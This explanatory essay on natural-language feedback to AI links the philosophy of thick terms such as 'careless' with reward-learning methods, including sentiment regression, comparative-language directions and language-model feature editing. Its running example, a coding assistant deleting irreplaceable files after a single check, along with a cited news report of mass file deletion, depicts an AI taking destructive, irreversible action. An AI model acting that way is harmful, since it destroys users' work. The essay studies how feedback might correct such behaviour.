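# Separating description from evaluation in natural language feedback to AI

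## What does calling an AI's work "careless" convey?

When people correct AI systems in ordinary language, many of the words they use, such as "rude", "safe" and "careless", both describe the AI's work and judge how good or bad it is. Some computer scientists have built systems that separate the description from the judgement to work out what the user wants. Philosophers have disputed since the mid-twentieth century whether description and judgement can be separated in words of this kind.

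Take a coding assistant, an AI system that can read, write and delete files on a programmer's computer. The programmer asks it to tidy a project folder. The assistant searches the code once for the names of some old data files, finds no mention of them, and deletes them. They were the only copy of last year's measurements, and a colleague's script was loading them by date, so their names appeared nowhere in the code. The programmer writes back: "That was careless." (Real losses of this sort occur. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* concerns a developer who lost that many files, allegedly to Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.)

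The programmer's three-word complaint concerns the precautions the assistant took before deleting, not its speed, manners or code quality. The programmer also judged those precautions too few, given what was at stake. The assistant now has a reason to act differently next time, though the programmer has not said how. The assistant might search more widely, make a backup, or ask.

Two other remarks would each have expressed only part of what "careless" conveys. "That was bad" conveys the judgement but almost nothing else. The assistant could not tell from it whether it had deleted the wrong files, taken too long or misread the request. "You ran one check" describes the precautions without judging them. Said angrily, it would sound like a reproach, but a programmer who was pleased to have the job done quickly could say the same thing. Even one check may be unnecessary in a folder of temporary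 files with a nightly backup.

### Thick and thin words

Philosophers call "careless" a thick term and "bad" a thin one. A thick term both describes and evaluates; a thin term evaluates with little or no description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "selfish". To call an act selfish is normally to count it as bad in some way, but not just any bad act qualifies, since the agent must also have put themselves ahead of others to some degree. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, describes thick concepts roughly as "value concepts with significant descriptive content", and the examples he collects from the literature include caution, prudence and discretion, all of them things the assistant lacked. (A concept, very roughly, is the meaning that a term expresses. Feedback arrives as words, so the talk here is mostly of terms.)

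Four more terms will come up often. The descriptive content of a word is what it expresses about how something is, apart from any evaluation. Its evaluative content is what it expresses or implies about how good or bad the thing is. Valence is whether the evaluation is positive or negative. "Thrifty" and "stingy", for example, describe similar conduct but usually differ in valence. The extension of a word is everything it correctly applies to. The extension of "careless" includes the deletion above, a letter posted without a stamp and a surgeon's failure to count the sponges. It excludes many cases in which someone made exactly one check, because one was enough.

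Two expressions can apply to the same things without having the same meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "water" and "H2O", which refer to the same substance although neither concept contains the other. Someone looking for a neutral substitute for "careless" might therefore want a phrase that means the same minus the judgement, or just one that applies to the same cases. The second kind of phrase could be enough for a machine that has to predict when its user will complain.

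The line between describing and evaluating is hard to draw. On what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the strong distinction, descriptions state facts, while evaluations express attitudes or give instructions and cannot state facts. The weak distinction takes "descriptive" to mean just "not evaluative" and leaves open whether evaluations can also state facts. This section uses the weak distinction. It doesn't define "evaluative", but nobody seems to have a neutral definition, and there are enough clear cases to work with ("red", "one check" and "forty files" are descriptive, while "good", "bad" and "ought" are evaluative).

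The vocabulary of thickness comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought words such as "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude" express "a union of fact and value". Their use is "world-guided": they can be applied rightly or wrongly, and people who have learned them can usually agree whether they fit a new case, though some disagreements at the margin never go away. Their use is also "action-guiding": when such a word fits, somebody often has a reason to do something, though not necessarily a decisive one. If the disk had been about to fill up and crash a hospital's booking system, the programmer might grant that the deletion was careless and still be glad of it. Williams's puzzle was how the use of a single word could both depend on the facts and bear on action.

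R. M. Hare already had an answer to that puzzle. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he divided evaluative words into primarily and secondarily evaluative ones, which correspond fairly well to thin and thick words. He based the division on two kinds of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he tied descriptive meaning to the conditions under which a statement is true, and prescriptive meaning to the imperatives that follow from it. Hare thought that thick and thin words both have both kinds of meaning, but differ in which kind is "more firmly attached". The test is to imagine people changing how they use the word. If Ebenezer Scrooge said "generous" with contempt, people would understand him, but if he applied it to selfish acts, they would think he had the word wrong. "Careless" is thick by the same test, because its descriptive meaning is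 more firmly attached. A programmer who loves speed might call the assistant "gloriously careless" and make sense, but one who called it careless for running forty relevant checks and asking permission before every deletion would seem to misunderstand the word.

Williams sums up Hare's picture by saying that a thick word applies to things because of its descriptive content and has a "prescriptive flag" attached to it. On this picture, "That was careless" means something like that the assistant deleted files after taking only such-and-such precautions, and that one ought not to do that. The description alone determines which cases the word covers, and all the evaluation is in the "ought". Williams thought this picture was wrong, for reasons that belong to the dispute over whether thick terms have separable parts.

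Williams's own characterisation has problems too. Thin words are supposed to guide action without being guided by the world, yet Eklund asks why the correct use of "good" should not also depend on what the world is like. Scanlon's *Thickness and Theory* (2003) questions what "world-guided" means. If it means only that a word has plenty of empirical content, then thick and thin differ by degree, since ideas like consent and privacy, which feature in quite general moral theories, also have plenty. And if, as Williams also held, a person must grasp the evaluative point of a thick word to apply it, then the facts alone do not guide its use.

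Scanlon's second point matters for the coding assistant. The session log records one search and forty deletions, but not why those files mattered or to whom, and whether one search was too few depends on both. "Careless" is still a thick term either way, because every account on offer treats it as very different from "bad". It remains unsettled how much of the word's meaning a machine could learn from the log.

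### The same deletion in numbers

Reward learning, the branch of computer science that supplies the other half of the subject, starts with a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. For the assistant, a state is the condition of the folder at a given moment and what the assistant has found out so far, and an action is a step such as listing files, searching the code or deleting something. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) write a trajectory as a list of state-action pairs, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), ..., and compute its reward by adding up the rewards of its steps.

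A whole session is too detailed to score directly, so designers often summarise it by features, which are measurable properties of behaviour. In work on robot arms, such as Yang and colleagues', typical features are speed and distance from a stove. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), each feature is a yes-or-no mark on a single step, and the marks are counted over the trajectory. For the assistant, one might count the steps that are checks and, separately, the files deleted without a backup. The features of a trajectory, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, conventionally written φ (phi).

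A reward function gives each piece of behaviour a number for how desirable it is. The simplest useful kind is linear:

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each feature φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, which is positive if the user wants more of the feature and negative if the user wants less. The reward, written w · φ, is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

The arithmetic below for two ways of tidying the folder uses invented numbers. The programmer weights each check at +3, each file deleted without backup at −0.5, and each minute of waiting at −1. A second programmer, in a hurry and working with files that are easy to replace, weights them at 0, −0.1 and −3.

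| | Checks | Files deleted without backup | Minutes | Reward, first programmer | Reward, hurried programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick deletion | 1 | 40 | 2 | 3 − 20 − 2 = −19 | 0 − 4 − 6 = −10 |
| Slower tidy-up | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12 − 0 − 6 = +6 | 0 − 0 − 18 = −18 |

The two programmers agree about every feature of both sessions but rank the sessions in opposite orders because their weights differ. The framework therefore seems to separate fact from value already, because it puts what happened in the φ column and what somebody cares about in the w column.

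Linearity keeps the reward simple, but it also means that a fourth check adds exactly as much reward as the first, and that a check before deleting a junk file adds as much as one before deleting an irreplaceable file. A designer can address this by adding a feature such as "checks on files that have no other copy", but somebody has to think of that feature first.

Only the user knows the weights w, and most users could not write them down. A reward learner is a system that infers the user's reward function from the user's choices, from demonstrations, or, in the cases discussed here, from what the user says.

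### A direction and a weight

The proposal is that feedback can be divided into a direction and a weight. The direction is which features the feedback concerns and whether it indicates more or less of them. The weight is how good or bad the speaker considers a change in that direction to be.

Published systems give examples of each part. Sumers and colleagues had pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent advice. Their method turns each message into a set of target features and a number for its sentiment. "I think Yellow is bad" becomes the feature yellow with a score of −16. Yang and colleagues trained a model on pairs of robot trajectories, each with a phrase such as "move faster" that "just describes a difference between the trajectories". The phrase is accurate if the robot moves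 faster in the second trajectory than in the first, even if the user would like it to slow down. It expresses a preference only when a user gives it as feedback. The next two sections explain how the two systems compute these things.

Run the three remarks about the deletion through this scheme. "You ran one check" gives a value on one feature and no weight. "That was bad" gives a negative weight and names no feature. Sumers and colleagues handle a similar message from their game, "Not a good move", by charging its score of −10 to all the features of whatever the player had just done. "That was careless" would then give both: a direction, towards fewer checks and fewer backups, and a negative weight on going that way. (Strictly, the remark does not hand the learner a value of w. It is evidence from which the learner estimates w, and one annoyed message is weak evidence.)

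The design resembles Hare's separation of description from evaluation, with a number in place of his "ought". A thick word such as "careless", which both describes and evaluates, is harder to place in this scheme than a purely descriptive or purely evaluative word. "I think Yellow is bad" names the feature it criticises, whereas "careless" limits the complaint to some features of the session without naming them, so a person or a system has to list them. Whether a neutral list can do this is both an engineering and a philosophical problem, and discussions of it tend to conflate three questions.

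One question is whether the meaning of "careless" has two distinct components, a description and an evaluation. Philosophers call the view that it does separability, and they disagree about it. A well-behaved robot would not settle the question. A failure to write the description down would not settle it either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, those who think thick terms have separable parts need not claim that any actual language has the words to state them.

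Another question is whether, in practice, a learner given a stream of remarks and a record of what the assistant did can recover directions and weights that predict what the programmer will want. Experiments can answer this, but a learner could succeed or fail whether or not the meaning of "careless" divides into description and evaluation. Even if the meaning doesn't divide, a learner could do well if, in the folders it happens to work on, careless deletions are nearly always the ones with few checks. It could also do badly when the meaning does divide, because nobody gave it a feature for whether a file can be replaced.

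Dividing "careless" into a description and an evaluation may lose something, even if the assistant can then predict the programmer's verdicts on deletions. The same programmer would also call the assistant careless for emailing the wrong client. If the assistant learned from the earlier remark only to give more weight to checks before deleting, it learned nothing that would lead it to double-check the address.

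## How is feedback split into a sentiment and a set of features?

The learner that Sumers and colleagues built for their shape-collecting game first extracts a sentiment score, ζ (zeta), and a vector of target features, f, from each message. It then uses regression to find feature weights that would explain the messages' sentiment. Computer scientists call the extraction step aspect-based sentiment analysis. Early work on it dealt with customer reviews, such as "great battery, dim screen", which praises one part of a phone and criticizes another.

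### Extracting the sentiment and the features

The system dates from 2020, before chatbots built on large language models were widely used, and it uses simple language processing. It splits each message at the punctuation marks and scores each piece with VADER, an off-the-shelf sentiment tool designed for social media posts. VADER returns a number between −1 and 1, which the system multiplies by 30. Sumers and colleagues tried several multipliers and kept the one that worked best. After multiplication, "Keep it up excellent" scores +17.

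A single number summarizes some remarks crudely. "Careless but quick" contains a criticism and a compliment, but it would get one score somewhere between the two. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues more generally that people's feedback is often mixed, emotional or uncertain, and that turning it into a number can be arbitrary.

Working out what a message is about is harder than scoring its sentiment. Sumers and colleagues took three forms of feedback from research on how human teachers correct pupils, and gave each form its own rule for identifying the features, f.

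| Form of feedback | Example from the game | What goes into f | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evaluative" | "Not a good move" | How often each feature occurred in what the learner just did | f = n(τ) |
| "Imperative" | "Top left would have been better" | How often each feature occurs in the actions the message points to | f = n(G(u)) |
| "Descriptive" | "I think Yellow is bad" | 1 for each feature the message names, 0 for the others | f = I(u) |

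Here τ is the learner's trajectory, u is the message, n is the number of features, G finds the actions that the message refers to, and I marks the features it mentions. A small classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled utterances, identifies which form a message has. G is little more than a text search for the names of corners, and I is little more than a text search for colours and shapes, with terms such as "pink" and "magenta". The system then rescales f so that its entries add up to 1, so a remark about a whole trajectory carries no more weight than a remark about one colour.

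The label "descriptive" can be confusing. "I think Yellow is bad" is evaluative in the philosophers' sense, since "bad" evaluates while describing very little. It counts as "descriptive feedback" because it names the feature at fault, whereas "Not a good move" leaves the learner to work that out. A message about how the game behaves, such as "the robot turns slowly", would be closer to what philosophers mean by description. Sumers and colleagues mention in a footnote that feedback could concern how the world responds to actions, but their method covers only preferences.

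*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the label just as loosely. It sorts feedback by whether the speaker means to evaluate, instruct or describe. Its example of describing is telling a household robot that a certain type of wooden surface "should always be cleaned with a special cleaner". The word "should" makes this an evaluation, or at least a recommendation.

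### Regressing the sentiment on the features

With ζ and f in hand, the system assumes that

ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²)

The sentiment of a message is the average of the weights of the features it concerns, taken according to their shares in f, plus noise. The noise is normally distributed with variance σ², which Sumers and colleagues set to 0.5. Before any message arrives, the learner assumes each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. This puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of object values that the players had seen in practice.

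Each message then updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the updated beliefs are the starting point for the next message. If yellow is treated as a single feature, "I think Yellow is bad", with its sentiment of −16, moves the weight from 0 to 25/25.5 × (−16), or about −15.7. The new weight is close to the message's sentiment because the assumed noise is much smaller than the initial uncertainty.

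This method infers a person's weights from what they say about someone else's behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers them from the person's own behaviour.

### How the method did in the game

To collect natural teaching language, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play ten episodes each. In each episode, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot among twenty objects worth between −10 and 10 points each, and the teacher then had unlimited time to type feedback. "Evaluative" feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, "descriptive" in 34% and "imperative" in 6%, with some episodes containing more than one form. Teachers tended to start by naming colours and shapes, then switched to plain praise and criticism as their learners improved.

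The researchers then built three artificial learners and had 148 new people teach them. The "literal" learner is the one described so far. The "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions about what people leave unsaid. If a message sounds neutral, it assigns a sentiment of +15, because teachers often typed just "pink circles" and meant that pink circles were good. It also lowers the weights of features the message did not mention. The third learner is a small neural network that maps the words and the trajectory directly to the weights, with no explicit split.

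| Learner | Average score in live play (% of the maximum) |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The literal learner and the network scored too close to tell which was better. The human pupils had the extra help of seeing their own scores, so the pragmatic learner may have been even closer to human performance than the table shows.

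The learner succeeds with "pink circles", a phrase that describes without evaluating, because it infers the evaluation from an assumption about why teachers mention things. By the same default, it would score "You ran one check", said in anger after the deletion, at +15 and treat it as praise. If the classifier also labeled the sentence "descriptive", the weight on checks would go up. The programmer wanted that result, but it would happen because the learner mistook anger for praise.

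The neural network failed particularly on "descriptive feedback" with a negative sentiment, such as "I think Yellow is bad." Teachers rarely named a feature to criticize it, so the network had few such examples to learn from, and it had learned to map feature words directly to rewards. The explicit split handles these messages better because it processes "yellow" and "bad" separately, so it doesn't need earlier examples of the two together. This advantage applies at least when the feature and the sentiment are in different words.

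This work is out of date as a guide to what machines can understand, since a current language model has no difficulty with "I think Yellow is bad". Working through the regression by hand for a thick word is still useful because it shows exactly where the word's descriptive content ends up.

### "That was careless" as a regression problem

The remark comments on what the assistant just did and names no feature on any list, so the natural class for it is "evaluative". Take only two features, checks and deletions without a backup, and count the deletion of the forty files as one step. The session then contains one check and one deletion, and each gets a share of 0.5 in f. Assume a sentiment of −10, the score that "Not a good move" received. Starting from 0, each weight moves to

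(25 × 0.5) / (25 × (0.5² + 0.5²) + 0.5) × (−10) = 12.5/13 × (−10) ≈ −9.6

The assistant has now learned that unprotected deletions and checks are equally bad. The programmer complained that there were too few checks, but the one check that took place got half the blame because it was part of the session. With these weights, the quick deletion scores −19.2 and a slower session with four checks and no unprotected deletion scores −38.5, so the assistant would still favor the quick deletion.

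The calculation discards what "careless" implies about precautions. "That was bad", "That was rude" and "That was ugly" would all have produced the same two weights, given the same sentiment score.

The method is meant to run over many messages, and it tracks the uncertainty in its estimates. After the first remark, the learner has a fairly precise estimate of the average of the two weights but no new information about the difference between them. Suppose the assistant's next session consists only of checks, and the programmer writes "Good job", scored at +10.

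| After the message | Weight on checks | Weight on deletions without backup |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| "That was careless" (−10) | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| "Good job" (+10) | +9.3 | −27.1 |

The signs are now right, because if checks are good, the regression has to attribute the first session's negative score to the deletion. But the learner worked this out by comparing two sessions, and the word "careless" contributed only its −10. Here the programmer happened to praise a session that separated the two features. In real work, checks and deletions usually occur together, and it could take many remarks to separate their effects.

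### A thick word fits neither class

Suppose instead that the system classifies "That was careless" as descriptive. It then needs an entry that links "careless" to one or more features. A list of synonyms is enough for colours, but for "careless" the designer has two options, and both have problems.

The designer could add a feature for carelessness, but someone would then have to write a rule for determining from a session log whether the precautions were enough. That rule would have to identify carelessness about as well as the programmer does. The learner would then only have to learn that the programmer dislikes carelessness, which was already fairly clear.

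The designer could instead link "careless" to existing features, such as checks and backups, but this repeats the earlier mistake. Unlike "yellow is bad", which criticizes a feature that is present, "careless" criticizes the absence of checks. If the designer attaches −10 to the feature "checks", the assistant again learns to avoid checking. The designer needs a signed entry that means "fewer checks", but the indicator I returns only zeros and ones. (Later systems learn such signed directions from comparisons like "move faster".) Even with the correct sign, the entry would equate carelessness with few checks everywhere, even where one check is enough.

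If the system classes "careless" as "evaluative", it loses the description, and if it classes it as "descriptive", it needs a feature defined in advance that captures the description. The "imperative" class doesn't solve this problem. "You should have been more careful" does point to better actions, such as searching by date, making a backup or asking first, but to find them G would need the same knowledge of what being careful means in this folder.

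### What the choice of words gives away

People learn more from "careless" than from "bad" partly because they know the speaker could have picked another word. A programmer annoyed about the delay would have written "slow". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), the successor to the game study, modelled a listener that draws conclusions from such choices, although none of the messages involved thick words.

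In a mushroom-picking task, a guide knows the value of every colour and texture and advises tourists who do not. The guide can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to take, or a description, which pairs a feature with a value, as in ⟨Blue, −2⟩. The "description" therefore includes an evaluation, but because the value is a separate number, the listener doesn't need to separate it from the feature.

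The model has three layers:

1. A literal listener takes each message at face value. On hearing ⟨Blue, −2⟩ it rules out every set of weights in which blue is not worth −2, and on hearing an instruction it takes that mushroom if it can.
2. A speaker chooses messages according to how well the literal listener would do after hearing them. The probability of a message u, given weights w, is proportional to exp(β · U(u, w)), where U is the reward the listener would earn and β sets how reliably the speaker picks the best message.
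3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker. The probability it gives to a set of weights is proportional to the chance that a speaker with those weights would have sent this message, times the prior probability of the weights.

How useful a message is depends on how long the tourist will be alone. If the tourist visits H patches and the guide can see only the first, the speaker's utility is

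U = (1/H) × (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in later patches)

With a horizon of H = 1, an instruction is the best advice. As H grows, descriptions do better because they also apply to patches nobody has seen yet. In one simulation with a long horizon, the speaker describes a colour that makes no difference in the current patch.

Sumers and colleagues tested the model on 99 people, who chose 2,772 messages from drop-down menus. The literal listener earned an average future reward of 0.79 from those messages, while a pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon along with the weights earned 0.94. Pragmatic reasoning added 0.42 on average for instructions, which leave the speaker's preferences unstated, but lost 0.07 for descriptions, which state them. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate when doing so would steer the tourist better, for instance by calling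 a +1 feature +2, but the guides nearly always reported the true value.

A pragmatic listener could draw inferences from the programmer's choice of "careless" over "slow" or "rude". But it has to start from a literal listener that already maps each word to features. In the 2022 model, speaker and listener share this mapping by assumption, so the model doesn't provide the missing entry for "careless".

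In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) learned the link between words and preferences from data. In their example, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would identify the same booking. This choice of words suggests that the customer cares about the airline and may only be tolerating the price. Similarly, the programmer could call the same session "the quick one" or "the careless one", and the two phrases would reveal quite different preferences.

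In their model, customers speak partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like in general. The model chose the best of three flights in new situations 59.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A version using only which flight the customer meant reached 52.8%, and one using only the wording reached 57.8%, so most of the useful information was in the wording. The model could learn from wording because its training data paired what people wrote with their known preferences over eight features of flights. Nobody has comparable data for "careless", which would have to cover deletions, emails and everything else the assistant does.

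### "Descriptive feedback" with no words in it

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of judging features but doesn't use language. It compares six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and motorway driving. It defines "descriptive feedback" as "a qualitative judgment about features", which assigns a reward value to a set of states and actions. This definition makes the evaluation explicit, as the 2022 pairs did.

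A program generated all of this feedback. It sorted recorded states and actions into 10,000 clusters by similarity and averaged the true reward within each cluster. The reward learner then received the averages, as if someone had told it "situations like these are worth so much". Learners trained on these averages, or on comparisons between two clusters, generally did best, though learners trained on demonstrations did better in one swimming task. Added noise also degraded "descriptive feedback" less than it degraded ratings and comparisons.

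These results are weak evidence about human remarks. The simulated describer reports the average true reward of a small cluster to full precision, while the simulated rater gives one mark out of ten to a stretch of up to fifty steps. Some of the advantage probably comes from that difference. Metz and colleagues note that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

The clusters would also be a poor fit for "careless", because they group situations with similar measurements. An unprotected deletion would share a cluster with other deletions, many of them harmless, while an email to the wrong client would be in a different cluster with ordinary emails. The programmer would have to give negative feedback on carelessness separately in every cluster where it occurred.

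### Letting a language model choose the features

Part of the trouble with "careless" comes from the rule that every utterance has exactly one form. The regression does not need that rule. The vector f could hold just the features of the completed session that relate to precautions, which language models can now pick out.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to split the feedback. The user sits in a partly self-driving car and nudges the steering wheel while making a remark. The first model receives the remark, a description of the scene, the current weights and the change in features that the nudge produced, and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. The second proposes a positive or negative change to the weight of each relevant feature and gives a confidence from 0 to 1. A Bayesian update then combines the proposal with the nudge, relying more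 on the nudge when confidence is low and keeping the irrelevant weights close to their old values. For example, "Stay away!", said near a puddle and a traffic cone, may lead to cautious changes to the weights for both, while "Stay away from cones" leads to a confident change to the cone weight alone. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the system cut the error in the learned weights by more than 70% compared with learning from the physical corrections alone or combining the two signals by simpler rules.

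A system like this would probably handle "careless" much better than the 2020 regression. The first language model could mark checks and backups as relevant, but not minutes, and the second could propose raising the weight on checks. The sign would be correct, and nobody would have to write a dictionary entry. But Abi Nader and colleagues use a fixed set of features, so the update can use only what the designer thought to measure.

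*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses that limitation. Its system, FLEX, uses a language model to check whether the existing features capture what the user said. If they don't, the language model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. FLEX can then widen a feature that is too narrow, for example from "distance to the laptop" to "distance to electronics", and drop features that no longer matter. In seven simple navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who typed their own corrections also rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than two other methods.

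For the deletion, FLEX might add a feature that counts deleted files with no other copy, then widen it to all actions that nobody can undo, which would also cover the email to the wrong client. This is a hopeful guess, because the robot-arm tests involved keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from flammable things and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. Code that measures distance to a fragile object is far easier to write than code that checks whether a precaution was enough.

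FLEX also limits the role of language more strictly than the 2020 regression did. It uses language only to determine which features count, and the weights come entirely from demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives an example of what this leaves out. A user who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" names a feature and also indicates that the robot gives it too little weight, but FLEX uses only the feature. Similarly, it would use "careless" to identify precautions as a feature that matters, but ignore the complaint that there were too few.

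## How does a comparison become a direction in feature space?

The 2020 shape game marked each feature as mentioned or not mentioned, so it could not represent "fewer checks". Yang and colleagues' system instead learns each phrase as a direction, which can point towards less of something as well as more. It first learns what change in a robot's behaviour each phrase describes, then uses a particular user's remarks to work out which changes that user wants.

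The usual alternative is to show people two trajectories and ask which they prefer. Each answer gives at most one bit of information and no reason. Someone who picks the slower of two movements may like the speed or the arm's distance from the stove. "Move farther from the stove" removes this ambiguity, and the user needs to watch only one movement to say it.

### Learning what "faster" describes

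Each training example in the first stage contains two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase describing how B differs from A. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers called an embedding, written φ_A or φ_B. T5, a language model that Google released in 2019, turns the phrase into another list of the same length, written ψ (psi). The numbers in φ serve as features, but they have no names, and no single number has to represent a property such as speed.

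Training adjusts both networks so that the phrase's vector points the same way as the difference between the two trajectories. The quantity to be made small is the alignment loss:

L_align = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that this phrase goes with this pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first entry of φ is speed and the second is height. Trajectory A is (0.2, 0.5), B is (0.6, 0.5), and "move faster" has the vector (1, 0). The product is 0.4, σ gives 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If the phrase's vector had been (−1, 0), the loss would have been 0.91, and training would have reversed the vector. A second term in the loss keeps phrase vectors close to length 1 and trajectory embeddings no longer than 1. Without it, training could lower the loss just by making the vectors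 longer.

In a real pair, B may be faster than A but also higher and nearer the bottle, so one pair isn't enough to tell which difference "faster" refers to. The researchers therefore needed many pairs in which the other differences varied, and they trained simulated robots on randomly varied reward weights to get a wide range of behaviour. If the fast arms had always been the high ones, the vector for "move faster" would have pointed partly towards greater height.

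The label "move faster" is correct whenever B is faster, whether or not anyone wants more speed. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, the journal version of the work, that the label "does not suggest anything about a human's preference". This is a clear case of language learned as a neutral feature shift, because the first stage uses the phrases as descriptions even though they are grammatically commands.

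### Where the preference comes in

In the second stage, a user watches one trajectory, with embedding φ, and comments on it. The system adds the phrase's vector, ψ, to φ. The sum, φ + ψ, is the embedding of an imaginary trajectory that differs from the real one in the way the phrase describes. The system then assumes the user prefers the imaginary trajectory to the real one.

All the evaluation comes from that assumption. The learner's only reason to conclude that the user wants speed is that the user told the robot to "move faster." This is reasonable for requests, but the system treats every remark as a request. If a user said "faster than last time" just as an observation, the system would still take it as a request for speed.

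To turn the assumption into something a computer can learn from, Yang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r is the reward function, the probability that someone prefers trajectory X to trajectory Y is

P(X preferred to Y) = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)) = σ(r(X) − r(Y))

The probability that a person chooses one trajectory over another depends only on the difference in reward. It is 0.50 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when the first trajectory's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. The model therefore allows for people who sometimes choose the worse option, mostly when the options are close in reward.

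The learner fits r by minimising two losses. The *explicit* loss is −log P(imaginary trajectory preferred to the real one), averaged over all the user's remarks. The *implicit* loss accounts for what the user could have said instead. Someone who mentions the stove, when they could have mentioned speed or height, probably thinks that moving away from the stove would help most. The system draws k other phrases from a stored list, adds each one's vector to φ, and applies the same formula, assuming that the user prefers the change they asked for to each of these alternatives. Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic listener, in the mushroom-picking task, made similar inferences from the messages a guide did not send. In simulation, the two losses together worked better than either alone.

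### One learning step by hand

For example, suppose a linear reward r = w · φ has two features, speed and height. The learner starts with w = (0, 0), so neither feature affects the reward at first. The user says "move faster", which is represented by the vector ψ = (1, 0).

The difference in reward between the imaginary trajectory and the real one is

w · (φ + ψ) − w · φ = w · ψ

With w = (0, 0) this is 0, so the predicted probability that the user prefers the faster trajectory is σ(0) = 0.50. The explicit loss is −log σ(w · ψ), and its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − σ(w · ψ)) ψ, which here equals −0.5 × (1, 0). A step of size 1 against the gradient gives

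w = (0, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0)

The predicted preference rises to σ(0.5), or about 0.62. If the learner takes another step on the same remark, w becomes (0.88, 0) and the prediction rises to 0.71. The steps keep shrinking because the prediction gets closer to 1.

If w starts again at (0, 0) and the system draws one alternative phrase, "move higher", with vector (0, 1), the implicit loss contributes 0.5 × ((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (0.5, −0.5). The two losses together give w = (1, −0.5). The learner now predicts that the user dislikes height, which the user never mentioned. If the system also draws "move lower", the two effects on height cancel and w = (1, 0). The method therefore needs a reasonably balanced list of alternatives, or it will infer unwarranted preferences about features the user didn't mention.

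### The starting trajectory and the context

The starting trajectory φ dropped out of the calculation above, so with a linear reward, "move faster" changes the weights in the same way whether the arm was moving slowly or quickly.

This causes trouble for a user who likes a medium speed. The user tells a slow arm to move faster, and the explicit loss gives speed a weight of 0.5. Next the user sees a fast arm and says "move slower", with vector (−1, 0). The learner gave this preference a probability of only 0.38, so it lowers the weight by 0.62, to −0.12. A weight this close to zero implies that the user hardly cares about speed, even though the user corrected it both times.

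Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, which can represent this user's preferences. The difference r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) then depends on φ, so the reward can rise as a slow arm speeds up and fall once the arm is too fast. The network still needs enough remarks about arms moving at different speeds to learn where the reward should peak.

The phrase vector itself stays the same even with a neural network. T5 receives only the words, so "move faster" gets one vector for an empty table and for a table covered in glasses. The reward network may learn that the user welcomes the change in one place and not in the other, provided that φ carries information about the glasses. It cannot learn that the phrase asks for a different change. (A fixed step in the learned space could correspond to somewhat different physical changes from different starting points, but training discourages this, since one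 vector has to fit every pair labelled "faster".)

A fixed direction represents "faster" better than it represents "more careful", because "faster" means more speed everywhere, while "more careful" may mean slowing down near a glass and speeding up past a flame.

### Were any of the phrases thick?

Yang and colleagues' appendix lists the features behind the training phrases. For a simulated arm that lifts a cube, the features are the arm's height, speed, distance from the cube, distance from a bottle, and how well it lifts the cube. For an arm that presses a button, they are height, speed and distance from the button. The researchers wrote 40 phrases for the first task and 60 for the second, then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, expand the sets to 629 and 660 phrases.

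Nearly all the original phrases are physical, such as "Move closer to the cube" and "Give wider berth to the button". "Gentler", "safer" and "more careful" do not appear. The appendix omits the phrases GPT-3.5 added, which may include a few thick words.

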